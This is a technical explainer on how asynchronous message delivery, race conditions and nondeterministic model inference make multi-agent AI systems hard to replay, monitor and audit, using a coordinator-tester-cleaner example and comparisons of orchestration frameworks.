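# Asynchrony, nondeterminism and auditability in multi-component AI agent systems

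## Asynchronous agent systems and what it takes to investigate them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or calling other software. The agent carries out these actions through tools and uses the results to choose what to do next. A multi-component agent system combines several agents. Typically one agent, the coordinator, splits a task into subtasks, assigns them to other agents, the workers, and assembles their results. The coordinator is also called an "orchestrator" or "main agent", and a worker is also called a "subagent". Each worker has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text its model can take into account at one time. Many systems also have shared memory, such as a folder of files, a database or a task list, that more than one agent can read and change.

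These systems are now ordinary products. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping agents from interfering with one another, lists several. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code runs teams of parallel workers, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor run agents in the background, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. The benefit is modest so far, at least in programming. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that parallel workers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks.

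Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes two designs without a central coordinator. In a message bus, agents publish events and a router passes each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic. In a shared store, agents read and add to each other's findings. The guide warns that one alert on a message bus can set off a cascade across five agents, and that tracing and debugging it is harder than following a coordinator's sequential decisions. This is a vendor's practical advice, unsupported by measurements, but it states the concern fairly.

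### Parallel work is not asynchronous delivery

The coordinator in a synchronous system waits for all outstanding work to finish before its next step, while components in an asynchronous system keep working and handle each message or result when it arrives.

Anthropic's products have used both synchronous and asynchronous designs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the company's research agent had to wait for all its workers to finish before moving on. Anthropic wanted to remove this wait but said it had yet to solve problems with coordination, state management and error handling. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing a Claude Code coordinator that sends workers into the background "so work continues while results stream back".

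The research agent's workers already ran in parallel, though. Only the coordinator stood still. Programmers call the point where it stands still a barrier: the system holds results back there until all of them are available. Docker's *Background agents*, a page of software documentation, describes a plain example. A coordinator gives a waiting tool a list of background tasks. The tool returns once every task on the list has ended, including any that failed, and it returns the results in the order of the list. Which worker finished first makes no difference to the layout of what the coordinator's model reads. (There is a leak: if a time limit expires, the tool returns whatever is available, and timing matters again.)

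*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 test tasks built around this distinction. It compares two ways of delivering results from workers that run concurrently. Under "batched" delivery, the coordinator receives all results together after the last worker has stopped. Under asynchronous delivery, it keeps working and receives at most one new result each time the system calls its model. Knowing that a system "runs agents in parallel" is therefore not enough to tell whether arrival order can affect the coordinator.

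### An example: releasing a version nobody tested

We will use one small example throughout. Coordinator M manages a program, currently at version 1, in a folder that all the agents share. M asks worker T to test the program and worker E to clean up its code. T loads version 1 and starts the tests. While they run, E saves its changes, so the folder now holds version 2. T's tests finish and T reports "passed", which is true of version 1. M now has a passing test report and cleaned-up code, so it releases version 2, which no agent has tested.

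The case simplifies one from Zeng and colleagues, in which one worker's cleanup changes the code after another has reported passing tests, and no message flags the report as outdated. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Position*, in which one agent writes code that calls a function while another agent renames that function. Both do their own jobs correctly, but the program breaks. They argue that such accidents are more likely with language models than in ordinary software, because a model may think for seconds or minutes while a typical tool action takes milliseconds, so more can change before the model finishes thinking.

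If the agents take turns, M asks E to clean up and waits for it to finish. M then asks T to test, waits again, and releases. T can only find version 2 when it opens the folder, so its report covers exactly what M releases, and the error cannot arise.

If the agents took turns in the wrong order, with T before E, the error would return. But the mistake would then be in M's plan, visible to anyone who read it, and every run that followed the plan would repeat it. In the concurrent system, M's instructions are the same in successful and failed runs. The runs differ in whether E saved its work before T loaded the files. This is a race, a situation in which the outcome depends on which of two unordered events happens first.

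A report that names the version T tested would help, if the coordinator checks it. A barrier would not, because M would receive both reports at once, "passed" and "cleanup done", and could release version 2 just as before. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends separate working copies when tasks touch the same files. These stop workers from overwriting each other, but T would still have tested version 1 in its copy while E produced version 2 in another.

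### How fast schedules multiply

An event is one recorded occurrence in a run, such as a message sent, a model reply, a tool result or a write to shared memory. A run's schedule is the order in which its events actually took place. A system is nondeterministic if the same starting state and inputs can lead to more than one run.

If M waits for three results and takes them as they come, they can arrive in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The numbers get much worse once the workers' individual steps count. Suppose each worker goes through its own steps in a fixed order, but any other worker can act in between. Computer Things' *What makes concurrency so hard?* (2024), a newsletter essay on software design, gives the formula for workers with p₁, p₂, … steps:

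(p₁ + p₂ + …)! / (p₁! × p₂! × …)

The numerator counts every possible ordering of all the steps. Each worker's own steps run in a fixed order, so the denominator removes the orderings that would rearrange them. Two workers with five steps each give 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 interleavings. Adding a third worker with five steps raises the total to 15!/(5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756.

These figures overstate the practical problem, because most steps don't touch anything shared. Computer Things points out that three agents with four steps each have about 35,000 interleavings, but only 90 matter if just two steps per agent involve the outside world. In the example of M, T and E, only four events matter: T loads the files, T reports, E saves, and E reports. That leaves 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 schedules.

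| Schedule | Version T tested | Order in which reports reach M |
|---|---|---|
| T loads, T reports, E saves, E reports | 1 | T, E |
| T loads, E saves, T reports, E reports | 1 | T, E |
| T loads, E saves, E reports, T reports | 1 | E, T |
| E saves, E reports, T loads, T reports | 2 | E, T |
| E saves, T loads, E reports, T reports | 2 | E, T |
| E saves, T loads, T reports, E reports | 2 | T, E |

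In half of the schedules, M releases an untested version. The last column shows that both arrival orders occur with both versions, so if T's report doesn't name a version, an investigator with a perfect log of M's incoming messages cannot tell whether T tested the right code. That depends on the workers' interactions with the folder, which the log doesn't record.

*Determinism Is Not Enough*, an older article by Yang, Cui and colleagues, argues that conventional programs with several threads (strands of execution that share memory) are hard to understand because their runs can vary in so many ways, not because they vary at all. A coin toss is also nondeterministic, they note, but it is easy to understand because it has only two outcomes. They built systems that force programs to reuse a few schedules, or orders in which the threads' operations run, and got a parallel file-compression program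 down to two schedules for each number of threads, whatever the file contained. Without such limits, a developer trying to reproduce a failure needs both the exact input and the schedule that caused it.

The argument only partly applies to agents. The formula assumes that each worker's steps are known in advance, but a language model may take five steps in one run and eight in the next, even when the order of events is restricted.

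### What an investigator needs to be able to do

Suppose version 2 fails for users and someone has to find out why. Debugging the run takes several abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

Replay means running the program again while feeding it the recorded results, so that it retraces the original run. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a replay tool that records each point where an agent calls its model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, because these are the points where a new run can diverge. For M, T and E, the recorded results are not enough on their own, because the replay must also make E save after T loads the files. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) store the observed order of events separately from the dependencies between them, since the same dependencies may permit several schedules.

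To reproduce the failure afresh, the investigator does a rerun, starting the task again with live models and tools to see whether the failure recurs. If E happens to save first this time, the release is sound and the investigator has learned very little. A developer who changed M's instructions before the rerun might even conclude that the change had fixed the fault.

Monitoring happens during the run and would aim to stop M before the release. A monitor would have to determine that T loaded the files before E saved, but the order in which messages reach the monitor may not show this. It needs some information about which events happened before which, in the technical sense that the earlier event could have influenced the later one.

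Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run. In the example, even a complete trace, with all recorded events and the links between them, leaves room for dispute. The failure could be attributed to M releasing the program without checking the version, to M starting two jobs in parallel that should have run in sequence, or to T leaving the version number out of its report. Each answer is defensible and suggests a different repair.

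Auditability, which is broader than any of these, is the degree to which an outsider can establish from records what happened, in what order and on whose authority. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into questions an auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Attribution directly addresses who was responsible. Components that watch or control a live run can record evidence as events occur, which matters because, as Nian and colleagues stress, nobody can add a missing record afterwards. Replay helps the auditor check the record. If the program is given the recorded results but does not follow the recorded path, this suggests that something is missing.

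*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a traceable process doesn't have to repeat every model execution exactly, as long as it records how each accepted state came about and why the system accepted it. That seems right, and it means that a system could be auditable even if its models are quite unpredictable.

Gaps in the record are a more serious problem. Nian and colleagues prove that if the record lacks a field on which a rule depends, nobody can decide from it whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if the rule is "release only versions that have passed the tests", an auditor can't tell whether M's release complied when the logs contain no version numbers and nothing else that would establish the order of T's loading and E's saving. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a check of existing agent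 logs that rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

### Asynchrony or the model?

Are systems whose components react to messages as they arrive harder to replay, reproduce, monitor and diagnose than systems whose components take turns? How much of the difficulty comes from asynchrony rather than from the unpredictability of the language models inside?

Another view is that the models are the main obstacle and the schedule is a side issue, because a model can return different replies to identical input, so even a single agent may not repeat itself. The best data for this view come from Luan and colleagues, who collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks on web tasks. They restarted each task with the model's temperature, the setting that governs random choice among words, at zero. The same failure recurred in only 67.97% of reruns, and in all three attempts for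 41.42% of cases. Replaying the recorded run up to a chosen point and continuing live from there raised these figures to 80.78% and 52.43%.

Roughly a third of reruns did not reproduce the failure. The frameworks were built largely around deciding which agent acts next, so races between workers probably played a small part. The reruns used live tools as well as live models, and the experiment did not vary the schedule. It shows that reruns are unreliable for reasons other than message timing, but it does not estimate how much unreliability asynchrony would add.

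Yang, Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really problems of concurrent access to shared state. They limit the claim to systems whose agents read or change the same things, and concede that reasoning or planning may be the bottleneck where inputs are separate. Their case rests partly on relabelling failure categories from other people's studies, which does more to show that concurrency could explain those failures than that it is the correct explanation. The M, T and E example establishes the narrower point that even if all three models are perfectly repeatable, the release can still go wrong on one run and right on the next, because T and E may run at different speeds.

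The two causes also affect each other. When a model happens to write a longer answer, it finishes later. This changes the schedule, and therefore what the other agents read and how they answer. An investigator looking at one failed run sees only the end of that chain. Yang, Li and colleagues call it "prohibitively difficult in practice", with present tools, to tell whether a failure came from a race, a misunderstanding between agents or a model's own error.

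## Why one agent can behave differently on identical input

An agent given the same task twice may behave differently even when it works alone in a folder that nobody else touches and waits for each model reply and tool result before continuing. Races between agents can't explain the difference, because there is only one agent. How often its behavior differs under these conditions is the baseline for judging how much variation asynchrony adds.

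### Drawing the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. Software turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, with τ standing for the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / (exp(z₁ / τ) + exp(z₂ / τ) + …)

A sampler then draws a token according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the top-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software always picks that token.

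Random draws are the easiest source of variation to remove. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. On servers that handle many requests together, however, the standard routine may not give a request the same draws each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the open-source serving software SGLang, describes a sampler that avoids this problem by computing the random noise for each request from its seed. The same scores and the same seed then give the same token at any temperature.

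That only helps if the scores are the same, and often they aren't.

### The same sum, grouped differently

Each score is the result of many additions, and the computer rounds after each one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with numbers that keep three significant digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has to be rounded to three digits. Grouping the same additions differently can therefore change the result, because different amounts are rounded away.

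Suppose an agent is about to write either "release" or "retest", and each token's score is the sum of four numbers, again with three digits:

| Token | Numbers to add | Left to right: ((a + b) + c) + d | In pairs: (a + b) + (c + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "release" | 1000, 4, 4, 4 | 1000 | 1010 |
| "retest" | 1000, 6, −3, −3 | 1010 | 1000 |

In the first row, the computer adds 4 to 1000 three times, and each time the result, 1004, rounds back to 1000. If it adds the last two 4s together first, they make 8, which is large enough to change the rounded total. The agent writes "retest" if the computer adds from left to right and "release" if it adds in pairs. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because nothing random is involved.

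The numbers are contrived. Real models add up thousands of terms and usually keep more digits, so the discrepancies are very small. They matter only where two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. But a long reply has many positions where that can happen, and one changed token can change the rest of the text, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

### Why the grouping changes between runs

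Ordinary inference, the computation that produces a reply, hardly ever uses operations whose result depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that replies vary because the GPU's many parallel cores add their parts in whatever order they finish. Its test program multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and gets the same result to the last bit each time.

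The main cause is batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how this works with a row of four numbers and two processors. If the batch contains one request, one processor would be idle, so the program splits the row between them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, both processors have enough work, so each row stays on one processor, which computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Users can't see how many other requests share the batch, so the server looks nondeterministic to them, even though it would give the same replies if exactly the same set of requests came in again.

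So much of what passes for the model's own unpredictability is a timing effect one layer down, in the server. When strangers' requests happen to arrive determines how the server rounds. If workers T and E from the earlier example share a private server, they can land in each other's batches, and E's request may alter the rounding in T's reply without any message passing between them. (This is an inference from the mechanism, not a measured effect.)

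*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that vary besides batch size. A server may cut a long prompt into chunks whose size depends on the load. It may also keep the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them, or discard them when memory runs short and compute them again. This last variation is very common with agents because an agent typically sends its growing history back to the model at every step.

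Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

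### Deterministic inference in 2026

The remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, which means using the same grouping whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies in the Feynman test were identical. It also slows the server, which can no longer use the fastest grouping for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

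Developers of serving software adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang's two faster configurations by an average of 34.35%. In its hardest test, 50 trials with prompts of varying length produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and exactly one in deterministic mode. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another widely used server, still labels the feature a beta in late 2026, and operators have to switch it on. But the page lists many tested models, including several large ones.

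Qin and colleagues tested these modes. They call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state always get scores identical to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four production configurations they tested passed every comparison. The fourth, one of SGLang's, matched in 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed while generating text and scores computed by reading the same text back. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type, and the best matched in 256 of 296 comparisons across batch sizes.

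A difference in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. But an investigator can't assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" guarantees determinism for every model. Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they back it with computer-checked proofs.

The slowdown is probably the bigger obstacle. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation can cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower programs, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic inference is still largely confined to debugging and verification. Faster methods are emerging. CoRun processes each prompt on its own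 and then pads every batch to a fixed size, so the fast programs always run on inputs of the same shape. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant servers. However, its guarantee holds only while the hardware and software version stay the same, so someone who wants to reproduce a reply a year later would have to keep the old machine and software.

All of this applies to people who run open-weight models themselves. Customers of hosted services have much less control, and in some respects less than they used to. Anthropic has rejected requests with a non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The rule still applied to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the setting. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, customers who use that model through Amazon must either set the temperature to 1.0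 or omit it. Someone investigating an agent built on these models therefore can't set the temperature to zero.

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only a "best effort". It also provided a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its server configuration. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains that the older programming interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer one lacks it. Cohere goes further than either company, telling customers that the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, but it adds that model updates may end this.

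### Models and tools that change

Cohere's warning points to variation that builds up over weeks, whereas rounding differences can make two runs diverge even if they start in the same second.

A provider may change the model that a name refers to. The November 24 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that "chat-latest" now leads to a newer model and that OpenAI will keep updating it. A log that contains only this name doesn't identify the model that ran. OpenAI also told customers in its guide to the seed parameter to expect changes to the servers' numerical configuration a few times a year, which they could detect only by checking the system fingerprint. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on April 20, 2026, and every request to it now returns an error, so nobody can use Anthropic's service to rerun an agent that relied on that model.

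An agent's tools can also change between runs. On May 18, 2026, Anthropic's web search tool began to return richer data from US company filings. An agent that ran the same search on May 17 and May 19 could have read different text, with no change to the model or the agent's instructions. Search indexes also add and drop pages daily, and a clock returns a different time on each call. If worker T's tests download the newest release of a library, they can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday with the same code.

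Each source of variation needs its own remedy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in agents, addresses sampling with seeds and numerical variation with batch-invariant serving. Neither remedy helps when a search result changes, so an investigator needs a copy stored when the agent first received it.

### How small differences add up over fifty steps

Count one model call and the tool action that follows it as a step. Say that a step repeats if the same input gives exactly the same result as before, and suppose that this happens with probability 0.99. A run of 50 steps then repeats in full with probability

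0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each step of an agent's run independently has a 99% chance of repeating on identical input, about four in ten 50-step runs will differ somewhere. At 200 steps, the chance of an exact repeat falls to 13%. For a 50-step run to repeat exactly 95% of the time, each step would need about a 99.9% chance of repeating.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally reliable and that they are independent, meaning that a match at one step doesn't change the chance of a match at the next. Real runs break both assumptions. A shared cause can make differences occur together in the same runs. In the extreme case, a server update changes every step in 1% of runs and none in the other 99%, so each step repeats with probability 0.99, and so does the whole run.

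The figure of 0.99 is also a guess, and the right value depends heavily on how much the model writes. In the Feynman test, no reply appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. At that rate, an agent that writes long plans at every step would diverge almost at once. But the replies were identical for their first 102 tokens, and many tool calls are shorter than that, so an agent that mostly issues brief commands might do much better than 0.99.

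After the first difference, two runs can no longer match exactly, because the next prompt contains different text. The agent may open another file, find another clue and reach a different result. The runs may also converge on the same actions, since a differently phrased plan can lead to the same edit. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* cites two studies in which repeated runs diverged early without necessarily ending in different results. The 0.61 is therefore the chance of an identical run, and the chance of an equivalent outcome is higher. Luan and colleagues were counting outcomes when they reran failed tasks at temperature zero and saw the same failure about two times in three.

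### Letting the agent vary and checking what it produces

If runs can differ and still reach the same result, it may make more sense to control the result than the path, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* proposed in October 2026. The process starts from an accepted state, such as an approved version of a program. The agent may then take any route, but its work remains provisional until it passes an exit check. People set the conditions of that check in advance, and the agent cannot edit them. Work that passes becomes the next accepted state.

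The check covers only the properties that later steps depend on. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, then two results y and y′ count as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), however different they look. In the paper's example, an agent must make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. In one run, the agent writes the validation directly, and the result passes all seven conditions. In another, it uses a library that isn't on the approved list, and the check rejects the result. In a third, it writes quite different code from the first run, but the result passes and counts as equivalent to the first.

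This also reduces the number of steps that have to repeat. If there is an accepted state every ten steps, an investigator can restart from the last one. When each step repeats with probability 0.99, all ten repeat with probability about 0.90.

The scheme's weak point is the choice of properties. In the example, nobody specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, so two accepted programs can treat the same customer differently. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, though the paper cites measurements of one part. In most of the configurations tested, checking an agent's plan against a fixed format before it could use any tools removed the remaining variation.

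For coordinator M and its workers, the exit check could compare version numbers, which would have stopped the bad release. But the scheme requires that other parts of the process not see provisional work until it has passed the check. Agents that share a folder constantly violate this requirement. For example, T can load E's cleanup while it is still half-finished.

### What identical replies would leave open

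If the numerical problem were completely solved, and M, T and E all ran on a server that met Qin and colleagues' definition, identical prompts would yield identical replies. An investigator could then resend a recorded prompt to the same model and know that any difference in the reply came from a faulty record or a changed configuration.

However, Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude the timing of replies from the definition, so a system can satisfy the definition and still delay a request for any length of time. T and E could each write exactly the same words as in the previous run, but T might finish first on a quiet server and E on a busy one. If M handles reports as they come in, it reads "passed" and then "cleanup done" in one run, and the reverse in the other. Because these are different prompts, M may respond to them differently, even if it is perfectly deterministic and always gives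 the same response when the reports arrive in the same order.

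## How orchestration frameworks order messages and results

Whether M reads "passed" or "cleanup done" first depends on the orchestration framework, the software that starts the agents, carries their messages and calls their models. Frameworks differ in what picks the next event for an agent to handle, whether they record that choice, and what is lost when the program crashes. An investigator needs to know these things to tell what a framework's logs leave out.

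### A coordinator that waits for its workers

The best-documented synchronous design is the research agent described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five workers at once and waits for all of them to finish before either starting another set or stopping.

Anthropic has the lead agent wait for its workers because this "simplifies coordination". The drawbacks it lists are that the lead agent can't steer the workers, the workers can't coordinate with each other, and a single slow search can block the entire system. Without the wait, agents could start new workers as needed. Anthropic expected the extra speed to justify the added difficulty with coordination, state and errors once models could handle longer tasks.

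The untested release by M, T and E already involved both coordination and state. Errors can also spread between them. For example, if E crashes halfway through its cleanup, T may test the half-finished code and report a failure unrelated to the original program.

In the waiting design, M's model determines the order of work by choosing which workers go into the same set, and M's conversation records that choice. If M puts E in one set and T in the next, T can only test version 2. If both are in the same set, they race for the folder, and T's report can be stale despite the barrier. The log shows that T and E ran side by side, so an investigator can tell that a race was possible but not its outcome.

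Research agents seldom run into this, because their workers mostly search and read, which doesn't change what other workers see. But the same post recommends that workers save large outputs in external storage and give the coordinator only a reference, so that details aren't lost in retelling. A reference can also go stale if another worker edits the file before the coordinator opens it, in which case the coordinator reads something the reporting worker never wrote.

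Anthropic considered restarting from the beginning after a crash too expensive and too frustrating for users. Its system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agents' state, and resumes from the point of the error, so a crash should erase only the work since the last checkpoint. Anthropic also moves users to new software gradually and keeps the old version running so that updates don't break agents in mid-task. Two runs that start in the same minute may therefore use different code, so the version each run used also needs to be recorded.

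### What the waiting costs

Suppose M starts three workers that take 2, 3 and 20 minutes. Running them one after another would take 25 minutes. If they run in parallel with a barrier at the end, M gets all three results after 20 minutes, and the two quick results sit unread for 18 and 17 minutes.

Reading them early doesn't help by itself. If M only has to combine the three results into one answer, an asynchronous M also has to wait for minute 20. The gain comes from further work that can start sooner. Let worker i take tᵢ minutes, and let the follow-up to its result take fᵢ minutes. If there are enough workers and M's own thinking takes no time, the job takes

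with a barrier: max(t₁, t₂, t₃) + max(f₁, f₂, f₃)

without a barrier: max(t₁ + f₁, t₂ + f₂, t₃ + f₃)

If the 2-minute result needs 15 minutes of follow-up and the others need none, the job takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes with a barrier and max(17, 3, 20) = 20 minutes without one. If the 20-minute result needs the follow-up instead, both designs take 35 minutes. Under these assumptions, asynchrony never makes the job longer, but it doesn't make it shorter when the slowest worker also has the longest follow-up.

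Steering can save much more time. If three workers are looking for the cause of the same fault and the quickest finds it after 2 minutes, an asynchronous M can stop the other two and finish almost at once, while a synchronous M waits another 18 minutes for answers it no longer needs. A synchronous M waiting at the barrier also can't respond to outside events, such as a user changing the request or a server raising an alarm, until the slowest worker is done.

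Most published speed figures don't isolate the gain from handling results early. Anthropic reports that running workers and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but that was with the barrier in place. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the announcement of Kimi K2.5, according to which the model's swarm of workers can make up to 1,500 tool calls and finish a job up to 4.5 times faster than one agent. That figure also compares many workers with one, so it combines any gain from handling results early with the gain from parallel work.

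### Execution in rounds

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, puts barriers throughout a run. The developer draws a graph whose nodes are agents, tools or ordinary functions, and the software runs it in rounds. LangChain takes the scheme from Pregel, Google's system for large parallel computations on graphs, and describes three phases:

1. Plan. The software selects the nodes that subscribe to data that changed in the previous round.
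2. Execution. All selected nodes run in parallel. None of them can see what the others write during the round.
3. Update. The software applies all the writes to the shared state, and the next round begins.

Each item in the state has its own rule for merging new writes. By default a new value replaces the old one, while other rules add numbers or collect entries in a list. If the developer picks the wrong rule, parallel branches can lose each other's updates. The order of writes doesn't affect a sum, apart from rounding, but it does change the order of entries in a list. The software therefore also needs a fixed order for the writes within a round, or the merged result can depend on which worker finishes first.

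If the state holds the program itself in this example, M supplies version 1 in the first round and requests a test and a cleanup. In the second round, T and E run in parallel, and both read version 1. E writes version 2, which T can't read during that round. The update phase then leaves the state with version 2 and a "passed" report from the test of version 1. In the third round, M reads both and releases version 2.

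Six schedules, three of them harmful, have become a single path on which the stale report always gets through and the wrong release follows. That is worse for users if nobody has tested the program, though the developer's first test would reveal the fault. It is far better for an investigator, because almost any rerun will reproduce the fault. The repair is also visible in the graph, where an arrow from E to T makes T run one round later, on version 2.

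All this depends on keeping the program in the framework's own state. If the program stays in an ordinary folder, T and E open that folder during the execution phase, in whatever order their models and tools reach it. The race then returns, and the state at the end of the round contains "passed" and "cleanup done" whichever of them opened the folder first.

Microsoft Agent Framework works the same way and calls its nodes executors. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* promises that "Given the same input, the workflow always executes in the same order" and that there are no race conditions between rounds. But where a model's reply determines which executor runs next, a different reply changes the order, even if the workflow's input is the same. The second promise also does not rule out a race between two executors in the same round that write to the same folder.

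Barriers between steps make branches wait for each other, and the delay can be longer than in a system with one barrier at the end. Microsoft warns about graphs with a chain of steps in one branch and a single slow executor in the other. If the chain has steps of 2 and 3 minutes and the slow executor takes 20, the second step can't start until minute 20 and ends at minute 23. Alone, the chain would have finished in 5 minutes. Microsoft advises combining the chain into one executor, which cuts the total to 20 minutes. But this removes the boundary between the two steps, so the framework no longer saves the state there and the record of the run is less complete.

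Both frameworks can save their state at the boundary of each round, so a crash loses at most the unfinished round. LangGraph also has a newer storage option, still in beta, that keeps only each round's writes and recomputes the merged value on demand. LangChain warns developers not to use the clock or random numbers in the merging rule, because the merged value would then differ at each reconstruction. If a developer did use them, an investigator could load the same complete record twice and get two different states.

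### Actors that react to each message

The core of AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft framework, has not used rounds since version 0.4. Microsoft's *AutoGen Core*, the page for the core package, describes the agents as actors. An actor is a component with private state that acts only when it receives a message and affects other actors only by sending them messages.

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime* contains the basic program that connects these agents. Microsoft intends it for development and standalone applications, not for heavy traffic. The program puts all messages into one queue in order of arrival. It starts a task to handle the first message, then moves on to the next without waiting for that task to end. When an agent finishes, its reply joins the back of the queue. The queue therefore fixes the order in which agents start on messages, but not the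 order in which they finish.

Everything runs on a single thread, so only one agent's code is active at any instant. Races can still occur because agents spend nearly all their time waiting for models and tools, and other agents run during those waits. A single agent can also work on two messages at once, which a textbook actor would not do. M may call its model to decide how to handle T's report, then start on E's report before the model responds. Unless M's developer prevents this, M makes two overlapping decisions, each of which may ignore the other.

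Suppose M sends "test" to T and then "clean up" to E. T starts first and calls its model, and E calls its own model while T waits. If T then loads version 1 and E saves version 2 while the tests run, T's report is stale, just as in the other designs.

The release can also go wrong later, even if T names the version it tested and M checks it. Suppose "passed, version 1" arrives while E is still working. M finds version 1 in the folder and decides to release. While M's model is writing out that decision, E saves version 2, and the release command picks up version 2 instead. A barrier after both jobs would have prevented this, because E would have finished before M decided anything.

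The program logs each message when an agent sends it and again on delivery, recording the content, the sender and the kind of message. These entries omit the message's ID, and when an agent broadcasts to several others, the delivery entries also leave the receiver blank. Optional tracing can fill in some of the missing information. T's and E's visits to the folder are recorded only if their tools keep their own logs.

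A crash can lose messages because the queue exists only in memory, and the function that saves state covers the agents but not the queue. Even the ordinary stop command discards the messages still waiting. Suppose M has read "passed" and saved its state, and E has saved version 2 and put its report in the queue. This order of events is harmless if the report reaches M, but if the machine fails first, M restarts with a record that the tests passed and never receives the report of the cleanup.

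A system can also lose a message without crashing. Anthropic warns that if the router in a message bus misdirects or drops an event, the system fails silently and doesn't act on the event.

### Microsoft and Anthropic moved in opposite directions

Microsoft calls Agent Framework the direct successor to AutoGen, and the same teams built it. According to Microsoft's migration guide, developers still define an agent with a model, instructions and tools, and agents can still do other things while they wait for input and output. The graph that runs in rounds replaced the event-driven core. In the guide, workflows run in a single process and distributed execution is still planned. Microsoft (2026) has since added durable workflows.

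An AutoGen agent keeps its conversation history between calls, so a coordinator that called the same agent twice at once could mix two tasks in the same history. Developers who gave a coordinator another agent as a tool therefore had to turn off parallel tool calls. Agents in the new framework keep no history by default, so this restriction is gone.

Engineers who had built an actor system chose rounds for its successor, and they list predictable order, reliable checkpoints and simpler reasoning as the benefits. This is some evidence that the asynchronous design was harder to work with, but it isn't strong, because the frameworks differ in many other ways and business customers with fixed procedures may want a fixed order for its own sake.

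Anthropic has taken the opposite approach, at least in its programming agent, Claude Code, reversing the design of June 2025. According to *Create custom subagents*, a page in the current Claude Code documentation, workers now start in the background by default, and their results reach the coordinator as notifications in later turns. In an ordinary interactive session, the coordinator can't choose to wait for a worker unless the user first turns off a setting that lets Claude start copies of itself with the whole conversation so far.

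The reversal is only partial, because a worker may start its own workers, to a depth of three layers, and normally waits for their reports before it finishes. A run can therefore be asynchronous at the top and synchronous further down. An investigator has to work out which rule each part of the run followed, with up to 20 workers running at once by default.

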